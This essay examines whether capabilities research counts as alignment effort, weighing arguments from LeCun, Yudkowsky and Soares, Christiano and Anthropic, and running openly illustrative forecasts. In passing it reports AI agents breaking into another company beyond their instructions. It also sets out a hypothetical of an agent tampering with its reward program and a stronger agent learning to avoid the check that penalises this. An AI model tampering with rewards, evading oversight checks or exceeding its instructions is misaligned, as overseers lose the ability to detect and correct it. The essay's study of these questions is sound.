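Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they already help people build more capable successors. Answering that would require measuring both effects in comparable units. Chen and colleagues think alignment could progress more slowly than capability because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. They have not measured either rate. Chance variation in capabilities funding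 could show what happens to alignment research when capabilities research receives a little less money, but no one has found a source of such variation like the one Azoulay and colleagues used for medical grants.

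## Whether capabilities research counts as effort on alignment

Without a measurement of how much capabilities research helps alignment, people have to rely on arguments to decide how much of it to count. Some would count all of it, some part of it, and some almost none. Others think it makes alignment harder or leaves less time to work on alignment. Few of them discuss how to tally effort, so the counting rules below are inferences from what they say about capabilities research.

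### Safety as part of ordinary engineering

Yann LeCun thinks engineers will make AI safe in the course of making it work. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, given while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared AI to passenger jets. Nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people in the first transatlantic jet without testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, much of it too technical to explain to the public. A working jet engine has to run without exploding, so the people who made engines work also made them safer. By the same reasoning, all research that gets AI systems to do what people want counts as work on alignment.

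LeCun did not change his mind after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He blamed poor system design and called such incidents "totally preventable", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). In Seoul that October, he said AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also said AI improves gradually in many areas, so no system capable of dominating humanity will suddenly appear, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

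But LeCun's own views don't support counting most of today's AI research. He told TIME that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are an "off-ramp" on the road to truly intelligent machines. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that developers can train such models on common questions but will always miss many unusual ones. He wants systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning" (from a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*). *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him comparing worry about superhuman AI today to worry about turbojet safety in 1920, before anyone had built a turbojet. If he is right, very little of the research so far counts as effort on aligning superhuman AI. Counting all of it makes sense for someone who shares his view of engineering but expects today's methods to lead to superhuman systems.

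The main objection also comes from the history of aviation. TIME's editors added a note to the interview pointing out that the trial and error behind safe air travel killed thousands of passengers. The industry survived each crash and learned from it, but a sufficiently powerful AI system might not leave people a chance to learn. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) accepts that safety will become essential to usefulness as AI systems act more independently, but argues that markets and institutions adapt too slowly for anyone to rely on this.

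LeCun also left out part of the problem when he said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI had not asked them to attack another company, and alignment research is partly about the difference between what people ask for and what they intend.

### Work that misses the hard part

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that almost all existing research, including much of what other people call alignment research, fails to address the hard part of alignment. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, but many different goals could produce that behaviour.

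One of their comparisons is with evolution. People evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet foods were rich in energy. They later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who had watched only early humans could not easily have predicted this. Similarly, a system that behaves well in training may pursue quite different goals once it has more options.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to overpower people, but the method they choose has to work the first time on a system that could. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs. On this view, making a chatbot more polite or more accurate adds little or nothing to the tally of alignment effort.

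Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, gave probably the most direct reply in 2022. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn something useful before then. Researchers can deliberately produce small versions of the expected failures in weaker systems and study how to prevent them. If progress is gradual, as LeCun claims, that would also help, because each generation of systems would differ only slightly from the one before it.

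Those lessons may not hold for more capable agents. A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) gives a hypothetical example. Alice trains an agent in an environment that contains the program that calculates its reward, and the agent learns to tamper with the program. She changes the program to penalise the agent whenever a simple search shows that tampering would be easy, and the tampering stops. But a more capable agent might learn how the program works while doing harmless things and combine what it knows only later, without having triggered the penalty. Alice's experiment is evidence about the weaker agent, but it can't show by itself how far the result applies to the stronger one.

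### Problems that appear only in capable models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some of the most serious problems may arise only in AI systems close to human level, and that researchers will struggle to solve them without access to such systems. Some proposed solutions also need capable models. For example, having two models debate a question in front of a human judge is pointless if neither can argue well. Anthropic uses this argument to justify building advanced models itself. It also accepts that alignment may be impossible, in which case it thinks its job would be to warn people.

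Christiano makes a narrower case for research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He expected the simple version to fail eventually. But the more advanced methods he wanted to study also learn from expensive human judgments, so researchers first had to show that this kind of training was practical. He rejects the general assumption that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. His argument therefore supports counting specific research that removes an obstacle to alignment, not a fixed percentage of everything AI companies do.

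The main objection is that the same research speeds up AI development. In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Someone replied that this was only 2% to 5% of that year's total AI investment, which the first reader had put at $200 billion to $500 billion, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by one to four weeks. The first reader thought the extra investment would speed up AGI three to five times as much as typical AI investment, and worried about a race between companies.

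They also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed. Some readers credited ChatGPT's success to its free and convenient interface, or thought training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well. Another pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and which some people believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the example is weak evidence.

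If other companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway, its early development made almost no long-run difference to AI capabilities. Christiano did not rely on this defence, because timing still matters. The same applies to benefits. Research that helped alignment only by arriving two years early should get credit for those two years, not for everything that later depended on it.

Anthropic's emphasis has also changed. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was advancing too quickly for researchers to keep building it safely, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. This is compatible with the 2023 argument, because researchers may need capable models to study but still get little help from new ones that arrive faster than anyone can study the old ones.

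### Research that makes the problem harder

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that safety researchers should aim to improve safety relative to general capabilities. They advised against safety projects that also speed up general progress, because many others are already working on capabilities. Both later contributed to *Safetywashing*, the study that examined which safety scores rise with capability.

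Their concern is similar to an older idea called differential technological development. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink and others developed the idea in 2022, emphasizing the order in which technologies arrive. Just as a vaccine is more useful before an outbreak, an alignment method is more useful if it is ready before the systems that need it.

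On this view, counting capabilities research as effort on alignment is a mistake, because such research increases the work that alignment requires or reduces the time available to do it.

Making alignment harder and leaving less time for it are separate effects of capabilities research. If the goal is to align whichever AI system is newest, each advance can make the problem harder. If the goal is to align a particular kind of system, such as one that can do any research a human can, building weaker systems first makes that system arrive sooner but no harder to align. The exception is when capabilities researchers choose a design that is harder to control than another equally capable one, for example because its written reasoning is harder to monitor.

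Christiano also argues that holding back useful methods may only postpone progress. People would underestimate what AI systems could do, then advance more abruptly when they found out. A commenter replied that it would be better for people to know what AI systems could do and still choose not to rush. Who is right depends on whether governments and companies would use the extra time, which is more a political question than a technical one.

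### What the disagreement depends on

LeCun, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that current methods will be enough for far more capable systems. LeCun expects a new design that engineers can make safe as they build it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the existing approach to produce a system that its makers cannot control. Anthropic and Christiano think some lessons will carry over, though neither claims that all will. Capabilities research counts partly as effort on alignment only if Anthropic and Christiano are right.

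People also use "alignment" for different goals. Someone who wants next year's coding assistant to follow instructions can count most of the research that makes such assistants reliable, but someone who wants to control a system more capable than any human should count only the part of that research that would still be useful for such a system. Two people who agree on every fact about current AI systems can therefore give estimates of alignment effort that differ by a factor of a hundred.

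The last difference is about whether difficulty stays fixed. Every tally assumes that it does, including one that leaves capabilities research out.

### Counting the researchers

A list from September 2025 includes 68 active organisations that do technical AI safety research, with the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff. The same author's 2022 estimate was about 300. The number has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, according to the author's exponential fit. The list separately counts almost 500 people in governance, policy and advocacy, who are left out here because they do not work on the technical problem.

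"Technical AI safety" is broader than alignment because it includes people who test models for dangerous abilities or protect them from attack. But the list misses many people, because it covers organisations known for safety work and not individual researchers elsewhere. It gives 10 staff for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the center put the real figure at about 18. University groups that work on safety without using that label may not appear. The list also counts one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

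Estimates of the number of AI researchers are much rougher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an independent writer on AI, suggested in 2023 that plausibly 100,000 people were doing capabilities research, based mainly on conference attendance. Counting published authors would leave out many company engineers, while counting everyone with AI in their job title would include people who only use existing models. The calculation below assumes 100,000 researchers in 2025, or about 160 for each person on the safety list.

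### The forecast under each counting rule

Suppose technical safety staff continued to grow by 21% in 2026, to 750. If their number had always grown at that rate, their total effort so far would be about 5.8 times the latest year's, or 4,300 person-years. Suppose also that the number of AI researchers has always grown by 10% a year. There would then be 110,000 in 2026, and their total effort so far would be 11 times that year's, or 1,210,000 person-years. The 10% growth rate and the shares of 1% and 10% in the table are assumptions.

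The table shows the chance of solving alignment in the five years from 2027 to 2031 if both growth rates continue. In every row, the upper bound on difficulty is 200 times the tally, as in the earlier invented example.

| What counts | Tally at end of 2026 | Tally at end of 2031 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 4,300 | 11,200 | 18% |
| Safety research and 1% of AI research | 16,400 | 30,700 | 12% |
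| Safety research and 10% of AI research | 125,000 | 206,000 | 9% |
| Safety research and all AI research | 1,210,000 | 1,960,000 | 9% |
| Safety research, weighted by rising productivity | 3,000 | 12,600 | 27% |

These percentages show how the counting rules differ. They are not a serious prediction, because the factor of 200 is a guess and the only fact about alignment that the model uses is how much work people have done on it.

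The last row counts part of capabilities research in another way. It assumes that better models make each safety researcher 10% more productive every year, and measures all the work at 2026 productivity. This multiplicative model fits Anthropic's argument about capable models better than adding a fixed share of capabilities research does. Under it, capabilities research raises the forecast to 27%, whereas adding a share lowered it to 12% or 9%. People who agree that some capabilities research counts can therefore disagree about whether it is a reason for optimism.

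The number of AI researchers is uncertain, but it has almost no effect on the result. With 50,000 or 200,000 researchers in 2025 instead of 100,000, the full count still gives 9%. Their growth rate matters far more. If the number had always grown by 30% a year and continued to do so, the full count would give 25%.

Yudkowsky and Soares's position could justify an even smaller tally than the first row. The 2025 list puts four organisations under "agent foundations", the theoretical study of goals and reasoning that MIRI used to concentrate on. MIRI stopped this work in 2024 and turned to advocacy, which left about eight people at the other three. If MIRI had ten researchers from 2000 until it stopped, the four organisations have done roughly 300 person-years of work. Eight people would add only 40 in five years, which gives a chance of about 2%. The figure is low because so little work is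 planned, not because of any evidence about the problem's difficulty.

Setting the bound at 200 times the tally in every row also assumes that the hardest comparable problem relied on borrowed work as heavily as alignment does. Under the full count, its total work would be about 280 times its directed work. The ratios in the three case histories were much lower, from about 8 for the Covid-19 vaccines to about 40 for Fermat's Last Theorem.

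Suppose the hardest comparable problem took 200 times the directed effort that alignment has received so far, and borrowed in the same proportion as Fermat's Last Theorem. Counting either all AI research or 10% of it then gives a 14% chance, and counting 1% gives 15%. Counting only safety research still gives 18%. The four forecasts are much closer together than before because each rule now adds to both the bound and the tally. If the hardest problem had borrowed only as much as the Covid-19 vaccines did, the full count would give 28%, higher than any forecast in the table.

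### Why a larger tally can mean a harder problem

In the threshold model, researchers who have spent 4,300 person-years without success have ruled out only difficulties below 4,300 person-years. If the upper bound on difficulty is 200 times that tally, there is a one in four chance that the difficulty is below about 16,000 person-years and an even chance that it is below 61,000. An approach that few people have tried might still work.

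If all AI research counts, the failure so far rules out every difficulty below 1,210,000 person-years. The total effort needed for a one in four chance of success rises to 4.6 million person-years, and for an even chance to 17 million. More people contribute to this tally than to the safety-only one, but at the assumed growth rates it would take about 27 years to reach an even chance, compared with about 14 for the safety-only tally.

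Anyone who counts all AI research because safety is ordinary engineering has to accept that more than a million person-years of that engineering have not solved the problem. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the total is small, so the problem could be fairly easy and unsolved because hardly anyone has tried. Their pessimism therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as the need to succeed the first time.

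Most AI researchers were not looking for a way to control superhuman systems, so the optimist can cite Cotton-Barratt's condition that researchers could have recognised success, and give past AI research less weight as evidence. The optimist then has to explain why the same research should count in full as effort.

### When the target moves

If capability makes alignment harder, the tally has to keep up with a rising threshold. Suppose the tally z grows at a yearly rate f and the difficulty grows at a yearly rate h. Measured against today's difficulty, the tally then grows by a factor of only (1 + f) / (1 + h) each year. If y is the upper bound at today's difficulty, the chance of success within T years is

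T × [ln(1 + f) − ln(1 + h)] / ln(y/z)

as long as f is larger than h. If h is equal or larger, the chance is zero.

The next table assumes that total AI research grows by 10% a year and that difficulty rises at the same rate. The counting rules and tallies are the same as before.

| What counts | Fixed difficulty | Difficulty rising 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 18% | 9% |
| Safety research and 1% of AI research | 12% | 3% |
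| Safety research and all AI research | 9% | About 0% |
| Safety research, weighted by rising productivity | 27% | 18% |

Under the full count, the same research raises the tally and the difficulty by almost equal proportions, so the work makes no progress towards a solution. In the last row, better models help researchers exactly as much as they add to the problem, so the forecast is the same as if capabilities research had no effect. Whether capabilities research helps alignment overall therefore depends on how these two rates compare, and a single share cannot express both.

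Cotton-Barratt's model also assumes that a problem stays solved, and this formula cannot correct for that. A method that aligns one generation of AI systems may fail on the next, so researchers could reach the threshold in 2028 and fall below it again in 2030. The model calculates only the chance of having solved alignment at some point, which would then be higher than the chance of having a working solution when it matters most.

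Capabilities research is easier to account for if it only shortens the time available. The forecaster can then keep the difficulty of aligning a particular future system fixed and count fewer years of future work. If the forecaster counts only safety research, the chance of success is 18% over five years and 11% over three, a drop of about 3.6 percentage points for each lost year.

The discussion of Christiano's post attributed a speed-up of one to four weeks to ChatGPT, which at that rate corresponds to between 0.07 and 0.3 percentage points. Four weeks of work at the staffing assumed for 2031 is about 150 person-years. If RLHF was responsible for the whole speed-up and saved alignment researchers more than 150 person-years, it helped alignment on balance. If the speed-up was several months, as it could have been if ChatGPT started a race between companies, RLHF would have had to save them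 roughly a thousand person-years.
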